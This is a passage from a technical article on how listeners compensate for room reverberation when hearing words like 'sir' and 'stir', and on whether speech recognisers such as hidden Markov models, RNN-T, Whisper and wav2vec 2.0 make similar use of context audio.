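Listeners understand speech in a reverberant room better once they have some experience of the room, and about a second of speech can be enough to make the next word clearer. Psychologists call this perceptual compensation, a shift in how people identify a sound that allows for how its context has changed it. Much of the evidence comes from experiments with the English words "sir" and "stir".

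### How reverberation turns "stir" into "sir"

To say "stir", a speaker makes the hiss of [s] (square brackets mark speech sounds, not letters) and then presses the tongue against the ridge behind the teeth. This blocks the air, and for a few hundredths of a second there is almost no sound. The tongue then drops, the air escapes in a short burst and the vowel begins. "Sir" has the same hiss and vowel without the gap, so the brief near-silence is an important sign that the word contains a [t].

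When someone says "stir" in a room, reflections of the [s] keep arriving during the silence before the [t]. The large office that supplied the reverberation for many of the experiments below had an RT60 of 969 milliseconds at 10 metres from the source, so sound there faded by about 3 dB every 50 milliseconds. If the silence lasts 50 milliseconds, the reflected hiss still has half its power when the silence ends. The hiss then seems to run straight into the vowel, and the listener hears "sir". Reflections also blur the burst of the [t].

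The consonants [p] and [k] depend on a similar silence, so they are vulnerable too. Together with [t], they make up more than a tenth of the speech sounds in casual American conversation. Yet people talk across large rooms without constantly missing these consonants.

### The sir-stir experiment

Watkins (2005), in *Perceptual compensation for effects of reverberation in speech identification*, tested whether listeners use the speech around a word to recover the missing [t]. Listeners heard the phrase "next you'll get … to click on" with a test word from an 11-step series running from a clear "sir" (step 0) to a clear "stir" (step 10).

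*Constancy in the perception of speech when the level of room-reflections varies* (Watkins, Makin and Raimond, 2010) describes how all 11 steps from "sir" to "stir" came from one recording of "sir". A computer traces how the loudness of each word rises and falls, then divides the trace for "stir" by the trace for "sir", moment by moment. The result is used to adjust the volume of the "sir" recording over time. At full strength, this cuts a gap after the [s] and produces "stir". At lower strengths, the gap is shallower. The steps therefore differ only in this gap, the feature that reverberation damages.

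Watkins measured room impulse responses in a disused L-shaped office, using a loudspeaker in a dummy's head as the talker and a microphone in another dummy's ear as the listener. The two were either 0.32 metres apart ("near") or 10 metres apart ("far"). Convolving the context and the test word with these responses separately allows each to be set at a different distance. A "near-far" recording has a near context and a far test word, which would never happen in ordinary conversation because a talker's distance doesn't change that abruptly.

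The measure is the category boundary, the point in the series where a listener switches from "sir" to "stir":

category boundary = (number of "sir" answers / number of times each step was played) − 0.5

If a listener hears each step three times and answers "sir" to steps 0 to 5 and "stir" to the rest, they give 18 "sir" answers. The boundary is then 18/3 − 0.5 = 5.5, halfway between steps 5 and 6. A higher boundary means the listener needs a deeper gap to hear the [t].

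In *Revisiting perceptual compensation for effects of reverberation in speech identification*, Nielsen and Dau (2010) repeated the experiment with Watkins's recordings and six listeners. The average boundary was 2.9 when the context and test word were both near. It rose to 6.2 when only the test word was far, because reverberation had hidden the shallower gaps. When the context was far too, the boundary fell back to 3.2. The test word had the same reverberation in the last two conditions, so adding reverberation to the context made the [t] easier to hear.

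Watkins's further experiments narrowed down what listeners take from the context. Compensation persisted when the context and the test word came from different rooms, so listeners do not need to learn one room's exact pattern of reflections. It also persisted when the speech in the context ran backwards, so they do not need to understand the speech. But compensation shrank when Watkins reversed the reverberation, making the reflections build up before each sound instead of trailing after it. Watkins concluded that the important cue may be the tails that reverberation leaves at the ends of sounds.

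Listeners can also adjust to a room's reverberation using context that isn't speech. In *Steady-spectrum contexts and perceptual compensation for reverberation in speech identification*, Watkins and Makin (2007) used noises with a constant spectrum and fluctuating loudness as the context. These noises can produce substantial compensation if their loudness changes sharply enough for the reverberant tails to stand out.

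Listeners also seem to compensate separately in different frequency bands. Watkins and colleagues reduced speech to eight narrow bands of noise, each rising and falling with the speech in that band. The result sounds robotic but remains intelligible. They then added far reverberation to only four of the test word's bands. Listeners recovered the [t] when the context had far reverberation in the same four bands, but not when it was in the other four.

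Only one kind of context helped when speech from a nearby source occupied the context's remaining frequency bands. When the experimenters left those bands empty, both kinds helped, perhaps because the reverberant tails had spilled into neighbouring frequencies. Each version of the experiment had only six listeners. If the result is right, listeners adjust for the room before they combine the bands into something that sounds like speech.

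### More talkers and more consonants

Watkins's listeners heard one talker say one phrase repeatedly, which is unlike ordinary listening, and they could have learned the details of that one recording. Beeston, Brown and Watkins (2014), in *Perceptual compensation for the effects of reverberation on consonant identification*, therefore used 20 talkers and the test words "sir", "skur", "spur" and "stir". They also varied the surrounding words, as in "people note sir typically" and "I evoke stir precisely".

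Sixty listeners each heard 80 phrases once, through the left side of their headphones, and clicked on the word they had heard. The near and far reverberation came from Watkins's office. Beeston and colleagues also removed frequencies above 1, 1.5, 2, 3 or 4 kHz from the speech, to make the task hard enough for errors to appear.

With the limit at 4 kHz and everything near, the listeners made no errors in 240 answers. The selection of listeners guaranteed this. Beeston and colleagues excluded anyone who did not score above 90% in that condition, and since each person heard only four words in it, a single error was enough for exclusion. Eight people dropped out this way. The informative comparison is between the two conditions with a far test word. These were the answers when the context was near:

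| Spoken | Reported "sir" | Reported "skur" | Reported "spur" | Reported "stir" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sir | 56 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| skur | 9 | 46 | 3 | 2 |
| spur | 27 | 3 | 27 | 3 |
| stir | 23 | 2 | 1 | 34 |

And these were the answers when the context was far as well:

| Spoken | Reported "sir" | Reported "skur" | Reported "spur" | Reported "stir" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sir | 52 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
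| skur | 2 | 52 | 0 | 6 |
| spur | 4 | 3 | 47 | 6 |
| stir | 2 | 0 | 0 | 58 |

Correct answers rose from 163 of 240 (68%) after a near context to 209 (87%) after a far one. After a near context, 59 of the 77 errors were answers of "sir" to a word with a [k], [p] or [t], as one would expect if the tail of the [s] had filled the gap. After a far context, there were only 8 of these. Other errors rose from 18 to 23. Among them, wrong answers of "stir" rose from 8 to 19, including seven given when the word played was "sir". Listeners in the far context may sometimes have allowed for too much reverberation and heard a gap that wasn't there, although the numbers are small.

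### Relative information transmitted

The percentage of correct answers ignores this pattern in the errors. Someone who answered "sir" every time would get 25% right without having distinguished any of the words. Beeston and colleagues instead used relative information transmitted, a measure that Miller and Nicely applied to their confusion matrices in 1955. It treats the listener as a communication channel and gives the proportion of the information about the spoken word that survives in the answer:

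relative information transmitted = I(X; Y) / H(X)

Here X is the spoken word and Y is the answer. H(X) is the uncertainty about which word was spoken before anyone answers, measured in bits. Four equally common words give 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pick one out. I(X; Y) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the answer reduces that uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

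The sum runs over every cell of the matrix. For each cell, p(x, y) is the proportion of all trials that fell in it, p(x) is the proportion with that spoken word, and p(y) is the proportion with that answer. The ratio inside the logarithm compares how often the word and answer occurred together to how often they would have by chance.

The cell for "stir" correctly reported after a near context holds 34 of the 240 answers, a proportion of 0.142. "Stir" made up a quarter of the spoken words and 42 of the 240 answers, so the proportion expected by chance is 0.25 × 0.175 = 0.044. The observed proportion is about 3.2 times as large, and the cell contributes 0.142 × log₂(3.2), or about 0.24 bits. Adding up all the cells gives 0.75 bits, and dividing by 2 gives a relative information transmitted of about 0.38. The same calculation for the far context gives 1.32 bits and a relative value of about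 0.66.

Those figures come from pooling the answers of all 60 listeners. Beeston and colleagues calculated a score for each listener and averaged the scores, which gives higher values. Each person heard each word only once in a condition, so they could not give inconsistent answers to the same word. Someone who heard "spur" as "stir" and "stir" as "spur", and got the other two words right, would score a perfect 1, because each answer would still identify one word. Averaging individual scores can never give a lower result than pooling the answers, so a comparison with a recogniser needs to use the same method for both.

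### What listeners use, and how quickly

The far context helped only when the speech contained frequencies up to 3 or 4 kHz, and made no difference when the upper limit was 2 kHz or below. This fits the idea that listeners compensate separately in each frequency band, since the main cues to a [t] lie around 4 kHz. Alternatively, the filtering may have damaged the consonants too badly for any context to help.

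In the near-far condition, errors rose when the filter let through more sound above 2 kHz, although they normally fall as listeners get more of the spectrum. Beeston and colleagues suggest that the near context led listeners to expect little reverberation at those frequencies, so they mistook the reverberant tail of the [s] for part of the [s] itself.

Some of the information about the room comes from the test word. In a second experiment, with 60 listeners and six vowels, Beeston and colleagues cut off the reverberation after the end of the word. The cut came well after the consonant, so it could not have exposed or hidden the gap. Listeners made slightly more errors without this reverberation when the context was near or silent. The evidence is fairly weak, because the effect of the cut was not significant in the main analysis, and the later test in which it was significant (p = 0.017)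 counted each listener twice, once for each context.

A third experiment measured how much far context listeners need before they adjust. Forty people heard roughly one second of speech, then a test word beginning with [s] or [st]. The context started near and switched to far for its last 0, 62.5, 125, 250 or 500 milliseconds. Listeners missed the [t] in far test words less often as the far part got longer, and 500 milliseconds was enough to resolve most of the confusions. A longer far part might have helped more, but the experiment did not test one. The length of the far part did not affect how listeners heard near test words.

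### Does the far context help, or does the near context do harm?

A listener who does better after a far context than after a near one may have gained from the first or suffered from the second. Watkins's original experiment had no neutral condition to tell these apart. Nielsen and Dau had already failed to confirm the effect in a simulated room, as they reported in *Auditory compensation for reverberation in normal hearing listeners* (2007). In 2010 they reproduced Watkins's result with his own recordings, then played the far test word after silence and after several noises that contained no reverberation. The category boundaries were:

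| Context before the far test word | First experiment, 6 listeners | Second experiment, 13 listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Near speech | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Far speech | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Silence | not tested | 3.7 |
| White noise | 2.1 | not tested |
| Steady noise with the spectrum of speech | not tested | 3.3 |
| The same noise with a fluctuating loudness | not tested | 4.1 |

In both experiments, listeners heard the [t] about as well after silence as after far speech, but less well after near speech. Since silence gives no information about a room, Nielsen and Dau concluded that the near speech was making the [t] harder to hear, and that listeners might not be compensating for reverberation at all.

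One proposed cause is modulation masking, in which a sound with strong rises and falls in loudness briefly makes people less sensitive to similar rises and falls. Near speech fluctuates strongly, so it could make the gap in "stir", itself a fall followed by a rise, harder to notice. Far speech would mask the gap less because reverberation smooths its fluctuations. The boundary was higher after fluctuating noise than after steady noise (p = 0.03), which supports this explanation.

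Nielsen and Dau also pointed out that, in Watkins's data, a far context pushed even near test words towards "stir", though these words had hardly any reverberation. This is weaker evidence against compensation than it seems, because a listener who expects reverberation and allows for it in a word that has none would make the same shift.

The strongest reply to Nielsen and Dau comes from *Perceptual Compensation When Isolated Test Words Are Heard in Room Reverberation* (Watkins and Raimond, 2013). Every test word in Nielsen and Dau's second experiment was far, so listeners could learn what to expect from one trial to the next. Watkins and Raimond also played test words with nothing before them, but mixed near and far words unpredictably. Listeners then missed the [t] in far words, just as they had after near speech. Modulation masking cannot explain this, because no speech came before the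 test words. Watkins and Raimond suggest that listeners learn about the room from the test words themselves and use that information in later trials as long as the reverberation stays the same.

Beeston and colleagues' second experiment mixed near and far words and included a silent context. Listeners made the most errors on far words after near speech, fewer after silence and fewest after far speech. This suggests that far speech helped, since if near speech had only done harm, listeners should have done at least as well after silence as after far speech. However, silence gave no warning of when the word would come, which could have caused some errors. To allow for this, the researchers subtracted the errors on near words from the errors on far words in each context, and the order stayed the same. The correction is imperfect because surprise may cause more errors on words that are already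 hard to hear.

Watkins's results with reversed reverberation are also hard to explain by masking. Reversed reverberation smooths the fluctuations in speech about as much as ordinary reverberation does, so on the masking account it should mask the [t] equally little. Yet listeners lost most or all of the benefit when the reverberation tails ran backwards.

Together, the replies make a good case that a far context helps, but they do not show that a near context is harmless. If listeners compensate for reverberation, some harm is to be expected, because a listener who has adjusted to a dry room will misjudge a word with a long tail. The replies also do not fully explain why white noise gave the lowest boundary of all, even though a quarter of the test words in that experiment were near. Modulation masking may well explain part, but not all, of the effect of a near context.

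### Listening with two ears

Another line of research, led by Pavel Zahorik, measures how many words people recognise rather than where they place the boundary between two words. The listeners usually hear a simulated room through both ears, with a voice in front and noise to one side. In many of the experiments, the voice says sentences such as "Ready Baron go to blue one now", and the listeners report the colour and the number. Sometimes they hear speech from the same room first, and sometimes they hear the target speech without any speech before it and the room changes from trial to trial.

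Tsironis, Vlahou and colleagues (2024) reviewed Zahorik's and Watkins's work in *Adaptation to Reverberation for Speech Perception*. In one of Zahorik's experiments, hearing earlier speech from the same room improved word recognition by 18%. When listeners heard the sound through only one ear, just two of the 14 improved. This seems to contradict Watkins, whose listeners compensated for reverberation at least as well with one ear as with two. But Zahorik's listeners also had to separate a voice from noise coming from another direction, which is much harder with one ear and could have hidden any adjustment to the room.

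Earlier speech can help listeners for reasons that have little to do with the room, such as getting them used to the rhythm of the sentence. Brandewie (2012), in *Factors affecting speech intelligibility improvement with exposure to reverberant room listening environments*, proposed two processes, one that improves with exposure to the pattern of speech and another that reduces the effects of reverberation. The benefit from an introductory phrase can therefore include more than adjustment to the room, so an experiment needs a comparison phrase from a different room to isolate that adjustment.

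Tsironis and colleagues considered 661 studies from a search that ended in January 2022 and included 23 in their review. The methods differed too much to combine the results into one estimate. Zahorik's group had carried out 10 of the studies and Watkins's group 8, so the 23 studies are not fully independent evidence. Still, the two groups used different tasks, speech and ways of changing the reverberation, and both found that people adjust quickly. In one experiment, listeners needed between 850 milliseconds and 2.7 seconds to get the full benefit, depending on the noise level.

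The benefit also depends on how reverberant the room is. Zahorik's listeners gained most, about 20%, when the RT60 was around 1 second, and almost nothing when it was 3 seconds. A study of 16 consonants, without noise, found improvements of 5 to 7% at 2.5 seconds and only 1 to 2% at slightly over 3 seconds. In very reverberant rooms, the reflections may have destroyed too much of the signal for any adjustment to recover it. Listeners with hearing loss gained about as much from a familiar room as listeners with good hearing did, though they needed better conditions to understand the same number of words.

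Both groups' results suggest that the slow rise and fall in loudness matters most. In one of Zahorik's studies, the experimenters applied reverberation either to the loudness pattern in each frequency band or to the rapid vibrations underneath it. Listeners adjusted only in the first case. This agrees with Watkins's finding that noise with the right loudness pattern can stand in for speech.

It is less clear what listeners are estimating from these patterns. They could be judging the RT60, which is much the same wherever they sit, or the direct-to-reverberant ratio, which changes with the talker's distance. Tsironis and colleagues think listeners adjust so quickly that the direct-to-reverberant ratio is more likely. In a conversation around a table, the distance can change whenever someone new speaks, so a listener who took minutes to adjust would still be adjusting to one talker when the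 next began.

### Familiar kinds of room

People might also bring expectations from rooms they have been in before. In 2025 researchers at Macquarie University in Australia tested this with a sphere of 41 loudspeakers that recreated the sound of real rooms. As in Zahorik's experiments, listeners reported a colour and a number while noise came from one side. The room changed on every trial and was either a lecture room, an open-plan office or an underground car park, with RT60s of about 0.5, 1 and 2.4 seconds respectively. In all three rooms, longer introductory phrases helped listeners, up to a certain length.

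The researchers then recruited new listeners and replaced the lecture room with a living room, a highly reflective lift lobby or a room with no reflections. People did best in the office and the car park when the third room was the lecture room, even though the sound in those two spaces had not changed. The lecture room's reverberation was close to the average for indoor spaces. Hearing Review's *Study Reveals the Goldilocks Echo That Boosts Speech Understanding* puts the best reverberation time at about 400 milliseconds.

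That figure is more precise than the experiment allows. The nearest rooms tested had RT60s of 330 and about 460 milliseconds, and the advantage of the second over the first was only about 4 percentage points. Different groups of 10 or 11 people heard the different sets of rooms, so part of that small advantage could come from differences between the groups. There is stronger evidence that moderate reverberation is better than none or a great deal.

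The same researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front of the brain involved in planning and memory. Ten people received the pulses and 11 received a sham treatment. The two groups did equally well when the colour came at the start of the recording. As the introductory phrase grew longer, the sham group improved more than the group that received the pulses, which suggests that the disruption interfered with learning the room's acoustics. The pulses might instead have made it harder to attend to a longer sentence in loud noise. Testing the same people with long phrases in a room without reflections would help to separate the two explanations, since there would be no reverberation to learn.

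## Whether speech recognisers adjust to a reverberant room

Listeners identify a distant test word more easily when the speech before it is also distant. In *FFASR* (2026), a test of current recognisers in simulated rooms, the average word error rate rose from 4.4% for speech close to the microphone to 10.1% for distant speech with little noise. That increase doesn't show whether the recognisers made similar use of the context. Testing this requires an experiment that keeps the test word the same and changes the reverberation of the words around it. Researchers at the University of Sheffield ran one around 2010, and researchers at Amazon ran a similar one in 2020.

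### The Sheffield comparison

In *A computer model of perceptual compensation for reverberation*, Brown and Beeston gave a hidden Markov recogniser the same task as the listeners in the consonant experiment. It had to identify "sir", "skur", "spur" or "stir" in 80 phrases. The context and the test word were each near or far in Watkins's L-shaped room, and the phrases had no sound above 4 kHz.

The recogniser had a separate model for each of 39 speech sounds, so it could mistake one consonant for another. Brown and Beeston gave it the context words, so it only had to identify the test word. Brown, Palomäki and Beeston explain in *Progress report on automatic speech recognition studies* (2010) that when the recogniser had to transcribe the whole phrase, its errors on the context words caused further errors on the test word.

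The recogniser made the fewest errors when the context and the test word were both near. It made more when only the context was far, more again when only the test word was far, and the most when both were far. A far context therefore increased its errors on both near and far test words, whereas for listeners a far context made far test words easier.

The recogniser's design largely explains why it doesn't adjust to a reverberant room. A hidden Markov model gives each slice of sound a probability that depends only on the current state, such as the middle of a [t]. Speech from a second earlier can't change that probability, so it can't lead the recogniser to accept a shallower gap as a [t] in an echoing room. A far context can still impair recognition of the test word, because its reverberation spills into the start of the word.

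The recogniser's training did not prepare it for far speech. According to the progress report, a version trained on clean speech got about 40% of the test words wrong even when all the speech was near. Adding the near reverberation and the 4 kHz limit to the training speech halved that error rate, but far speech still differed from the speech it was trained on.

### Turning down a simulated ear

The Sheffield group then tried to build a recogniser that would compensate for reverberation, starting with an idea from physiology. Some nerve fibres run from the brain back to the inner ear and can reduce its response to sound, which physiologists think helps people follow speech in noise. In *Perceptual compensation for reverberation in human listeners and machines*, Beeston (2015) suggests that this might also help in reverberation, but acknowledges that there was little evidence either way.

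The model passes sound through a simulated outer and middle ear, then through filters that imitate the inner ear's response at different frequencies, and finally through simulated hair cells that convert vibration into nerve activity. A feedback loop measures how much the loudness of the context varies:

mean-to-peak ratio = average loudness / greatest loudness

Reverberation fills the quiet moments in speech, which raises the average relative to the peak. Beeston and Brown's *Low-level and high-level models of perceptual compensation for reverberation* gives an example in which the average-to-peak ratio is 0.19 for near speech and 0.32 for far speech. When the ratio is higher, the loop turns the simulated ear down further, which weakens quiet sounds more than loud ones. The fading tail of an [s] therefore shrinks while the [s] itself and the vowel stay strong, and the gap in "stir" becomes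 deeper again.

The model matched listeners well on Watkins's series from "sir" to "stir". Its category boundary rose when only the test word had the reverberation of a distant talker, and fell again when the context had it too. Like listeners, the model lost the benefit of the matching context when the reverberation was reversed in time.

The four-word task was harder. Brown and Beeston simplified the model for this task by turning the ear down by a fixed 4 dB whenever the context was far, instead of having the model assess the context. The table shows the answers to far test words, with each cell listing the number of "sir", "skur", "spur" and "stir" answers in that order. The listeners' answers come from a smaller set than the 240 per condition in the previous section.

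| Spoken | Listeners, near context | Listeners, far context | Model, near context | Model, far context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sir | 18, 0, 0, 2 | 16, 1, 1, 2 | 5, 12, 0, 3 | 11, 3, 2, 4 |
| skur | 3, 15, 0, 2 | 0, 16, 0, 4 | 1, 12, 3, 4 | 3, 12, 1, 4 |
| spur | 7, 2, 10, 1 | 2, 1, 14, 3 | 1, 14, 5, 0 | 1, 10, 7, 2 |
| stir | 8, 1, 1, 10 | 1, 0, 0, 19 | 2, 4, 3, 11 | 5, 5, 1, 9 |
| Correct, out of 80 | 53 | 65 | 33 | 39 |

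The listeners and the model both got more words right after a far context, but they improved on different words. The listeners' gains came from words with a [k], [p] or [t] after the [s], especially "stir", which rose from 10 correct answers to 19. The model's gain came from "sir", the only word without such a consonant. It identified "stir" slightly less often than before and reported it as "sir" five times instead of twice.

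After a near context, the model answered "skur" to more than half of all the words. Turning down the model's ear made it answer "skur" less often, which corrected some of the words it had wrongly labelled "skur", but it didn't make the consonants easier to tell apart. Relative information transmitted, calculated from the pooled answers in the table, rises from 0.35 to 0.56 for the listeners and falls from 0.15 to 0.14 for the model.

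Beeston and Brown compared the errors with a statistic called phi-squared, which is 0 when two sets of answers to a word have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap at all. With 20 answers from the listeners and 20 from the model, it is

phi-squared = (1/40) × Σ (h − m)² / (h + m)

where h and m are the numbers of listener and model answers of one kind, and the sum runs over every kind of answer that occurred. For far "sir" after a near context, this gives (13²/23 + 12²/12 + 1²/5) / 40, or 0.49. The values for the four words ranged from 0.13 to 0.49 after a near context and from 0.07 to 0.31 after a far one. Two groups of listeners with identical habits would differ by up to about 0.08 on average, simply because 20 answers is a small sample.

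In Watkins's series, "sir" and "stir" differ only in the gap, so deepening it is enough to separate them. Natural recordings of "skur", "spur" and "stir" all have a gap, so listeners have to tell them apart by the burst that follows and the start of the vowel. Beeston and Brown conclude that the model restored the dips in loudness but not these finer cues. They add that the model may have had too little training data. It also turned down every frequency by the same amount, while listeners seem to compensate separately in different frequency bands.

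### Two acoustic models in parallel

The group's next model left the ear alone and changed what the recogniser expected to hear. Brown, Palomäki and Beeston, in *Compensation for the effects of reverberation on automatic speech recognition*, trained one acoustic model on near speech and another on far speech. The far model's idea of a [t] includes a gap partly full of reverberation. For each slice of sound x(t), the recogniser combines the two:

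log p(x(t) | both) = a(t) × log p(x(t) | near) + (1 − a(t)) × log p(x(t) | far)

Here p(x(t) | near) is the probability that the near model gives to that slice for a particular state, and a(t) is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the slice contains fading hiss and the state is the gap in a [t]. In the near model, this gap is normally silent, so the slice gets a probability of 0.0001, while the far model gives it 0.01. The combined value is 0.0001 with a weight of 1, 0.001 with a weight of 0.5, and 0.01 with a weight of 0. A far context lowers the weight, so hiss in the gap counts less against "stir".

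In one version, the researchers set the weight to 1 for a near context and 0 for a far one. In another, the recogniser set the weight by calculating the mean-to-peak ratio over 500 milliseconds of context and comparing it with typical values for near and far speech (Brown and Palomäki, 2011, *A model of perceptual constancy based on acoustic feature selection*). It classified 83% of the contexts correctly. A third version compared how well the two acoustic models fitted the opening of the phrase, and classified 88% correctly. However, it made more errors when all the speech was far, so the context had less effect on its answers.

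The next table compares the version based on the mean-to-peak ratio with the simulated ear and the listeners. The last two columns show how many of the 60 far words with a [k], [p] or [t] were reported as "sir", the error that reverberation tends to cause in people.

| | Correct, near context | Correct, far context | Reported as "sir", near context | Reported as "sir", far context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
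| Listeners | 53 | 65 | 18 | 3 |
| Simulated ear | 33 | 39 | 4 | 9 |
| Parallel models | 58 | 66 | 16 | 5 |

The parallel models reproduced the listeners' pattern. Phi-squared was below 0.09 for every word in all three conditions the researchers compared, about as close as a second group of listeners would probably come. Brown, Beeston and Palomäki (2012) published this approach, using the first 500 milliseconds of each phrase to set the weights, and reported the same close match.

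Part of that match was easy to achieve. The progress report describes a crude program that compared each far test word with 80 stored examples and chose the closest. It made 35 errors, 30 of which were "sir". The bias towards "sir" after a near context therefore results largely from what reverberation does to the sound, and many systems might reproduce it. The fall in "sir" answers after a far context is better evidence of compensation, and only the parallel models showed it.

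However, the researchers had built that fall into the design. The recogniser had separate models for exactly the two distances in the test, and it had trained on the test phrases. Brown and Palomäki say that it needed this to approach human accuracy. The result shows that switching between expectations is enough to produce errors like a listener's, but not that listeners switch in this way or that the recogniser would cope with a new room.

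In this model, help from a far context and harm from a near one have the same cause, since the far context selects the right acoustic model for a far word and the near context selects the wrong one. The model makes no prediction for a word after silence until someone chooses a default weight. Brown and Palomäki mention that the recogniser could start with a prior expectation about the room, which would supply that weight.

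### Context audio in a neural recogniser

A neural recogniser may learn to use earlier audio as context without being designed to. Schwarz, Sklyar and Wiesler (2020), in *Improving RNN-T ASR Accuracy Using Context Audio*, studied recognisers for Amazon's voice assistant. A typical recording contains the word "Alexa", perhaps a pause, and then a command such as "play some music". To save computation, the usual system transcribes only the command, so it loses any information the earlier audio contains about the voice and the room.

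Schwarz and colleagues used a recurrent neural network transducer (RNN-T). Its encoder processes the sound in order, one step every 30 milliseconds, and carries a memory from each step to the next. A second network processes the text so far, and a third combines the two outputs to select the next piece of text. They trained one version on separate segments. For the other, they ran the encoder over the whole recording, usually 3 to 15 seconds, but scored it only on the parts with transcripts. This second version can store useful information from the earlier audio, although nothing in its training refers to rooms.

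They then added reverberation, either to the whole recording or only to the part that the recogniser had to transcribe. In the terms of the Sheffield experiments, these are roughly the far-far and near-far conditions. The figures are error rates relative to the version without context on the original recordings:

| Added reverberation | Trained without context | Trained with context | Effect of context on errors |
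|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.94 | 6.4% fewer |
| Whole recording | 1.85 | 1.51 | 18.4% fewer |
| Transcribed part only | 1.85 | 2.03 | 9.6% more |

The version without context never processes the earlier audio, so its error rate is the same in the last two rows. The version with context made about a third more errors when the earlier audio lacked the added reverberation. Listeners show an effect in the same direction, but the Sheffield group found the opposite in their hidden Markov recogniser.

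The comparison also includes a version that ignores the context, which Watkins's original experiment lacked. The context-trained version made fewer errors than this one when the context matched and more when it did not, so the context could both help and harm. However, the two versions are different networks, and the context-trained one had little training on audio that changes room halfway through.

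Adjustment to the room is only one possible explanation. Schwarz and colleagues wanted the recogniser to follow the person who had said "Alexa" and ignore other people. If a clear "Alexa" comes before an echoing command, the recogniser might treat the command as someone else talking across the room and partly ignore it. The version with context did no worse than the other on recordings in which the speaker did change, which counts against this explanation. But those recordings were so hard that both versions made about three times the usual number of errors, which could have hidden a small effect.

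Listeners get most of the benefit of a far context from half a second of it, and the encoder's memory was certainly longer than that. In one recording, Schwarz and colleagues measured how much a small change at each moment of the input would alter the recogniser's score for the final command. An "Alexa" about six seconds before the command still had a noticeable influence.

The experiment measured only the overall error rate, so it doesn't show whether matching context helped mainly with consonants that contain a gap, as it does for human listeners, or with all sounds equally. The original recordings also came from devices in people's homes, so the unaltered context already contained some reverberation.

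### How attention could allow compensation

wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper have no memory that passes from one moment to the next. Their Transformers mix information from across the recording with a calculation called attention. For each slice j, the network computes a key k(j), which describes what information the slice has to offer, and a value v(j), which contains that information. For each slice i it also computes a query q(i), which describes what would help to interpret slice i. All three are lists of numbers. The network then forms a weighted average of the values:

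output(i) = Σ w(i, j) × v(j)

w(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j) / √d) / Σ exp(q(i)·k(m) / √d)

The first sum runs over every slice j and the second over every slice m. The dot in q(i)·k(j) means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Each list has d entries. The better a slice's key matches the query, the more weight that slice's value gets.

Suppose slice i falls in the gap after the [s] of a "stir" spoken from far away, and contains fading hiss. From that slice alone, the hiss could be a continuing [s] or the reverberation of one that has ended. The query for slice i could match the keys of earlier slices where a loud sound had just stopped. If those slices also contain slowly fading sound, the output for slice i includes evidence that sounds in this room fade slowly, and later layers can treat the hiss as reverberation.

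Attention makes this calculation possible, but a network will learn it only if it reduces errors during training. It can help with ordinary recordings because the room usually stays the same from one sentence to the next. A network trained only on clean audiobooks would gain little from it.

*Beyond the Utterance* (Flynn and Ragni, 2026) provides evidence that recognisers use attention to pick up more than words. Flynn and Ragni trained recognisers on stretches of audio from 10 seconds to an hour long. On business calls, which differed from the podcasts in the training data, the recognisers made 11.5% fewer errors with up to 21.8 minutes of context than with 10 seconds. On podcasts, context beyond 20 to 80 seconds helped little, but longer context helped more when Flynn and Ragni added background music.

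Flynn and Ragni then replaced the more distant context with synthetic speech. The recogniser did better when the synthetic voice resembled the real speaker's, whatever words it spoke, so it must have been using the sound of the context as well as its words. They attribute this to the voice, but an imitation of a recorded voice may also copy some of the acoustics of the room and microphone, and the experiment doesn't separate these from the voice.

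### Noise and reverberation inside the encoder

A recogniser could remove background sound early, so that later layers represent only speech, or it could keep track of the sound and interpret the speech accordingly. Listeners seem to do something closer to the second with reverberation. In *Whisper-AT*, Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of each approach in Whisper.

Gong and colleagues played Whisper and other speech recognisers 2,000 short recordings of environmental sounds, such as dogs and car horns, in 50 categories. Without changing the networks, they trained a classifier on each layer of their encoders to name the category. A simple classifier on Whisper's last layer named 87% of the sounds correctly, which suggests that Whisper does not remove background sound. Classifiers did badly on the deepest layers of the other recognisers, including a version of wav2vec 2.0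 designed to resist noise. Whisper was also the most accurate of these recognisers at transcribing speech mixed with the same sounds.

Gong and colleagues also compared the 50 sound categories by measuring how much Whisper's error rate rose when the sound became much louder than the speech, and how well a classifier on Whisper's last layer could identify the sound. The error rate tended to rise less for sounds that the classifier identified well. Some of those sounds still raised it a lot, but few sounds that the classifier identified poorly raised it only a little. They conclude that Whisper represents the noise and then transcribes the speech in light of it.

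The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker, because neither a probing classifier nor a correlation across categories shows that the recogniser uses the information. A sound with a simple, steady spectrum might be easy to identify and also leave most of the speech audible. The two measures would then correlate even if Whisper never used the information about the noise.

Encoders also represent reverberation. In *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) added simulated reverberation with an RT60 of up to 2 seconds to studio recordings of speech, keeping the loudness constant. They predicted the RT60 from a weighted sum of the numbers in each network's last layer. The prediction accounted for 94% of the variation in RT60 for Whisper and 93% for wav2vec 2.0, with an average error of about 0.1 seconds.

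The same method accounted for 87% of the variation with VGGish, a network for general sound classification that doesn't transcribe speech. Information about the room therefore remains in many kinds of network, perhaps only because nothing in their training removes it. Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 have the information they would need to adjust for a room, but this doesn't show that they use it.

### A near-far test for current recognisers

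No published study appears to have run the near-far test on wav2vec 2.0, Whisper or a later recogniser. The experiment would be fairly simple and wouldn't need new listeners, since the Sheffield group has already collected answers from human listeners.

The recordings could use the same 80 phrases, with the context and the test word in every combination of near and far, and with reverberation from the context running into the test word as it would in a room. A recogniser gives the same answer each time it processes the same recording, so the test would need more talkers, phrases and rooms rather than repeated trials. The encoders of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper also use speech that comes after the test word, which could reveal the room as well as earlier speech does. Ending each recording at the test word would avoid this.

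Calculating the probability that the recogniser gives to each of the four candidates would be a better way to score the answers than reading an ordinary transcript. "Skur" isn't an English word, so Whisper might write "skirt" or "score" even if its encoder had represented the consonant correctly. For Whisper, the experimenter would supply the text of the context and multiply the probabilities that the decoder gives to the pieces of each candidate. For wav2vec 2.0, the experimenter would add up the probabilities of every sequence of letters and blanks that would produce the candidate over the slices containing the test word.

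For each recording X, the preference for "stir" over "sir" is then

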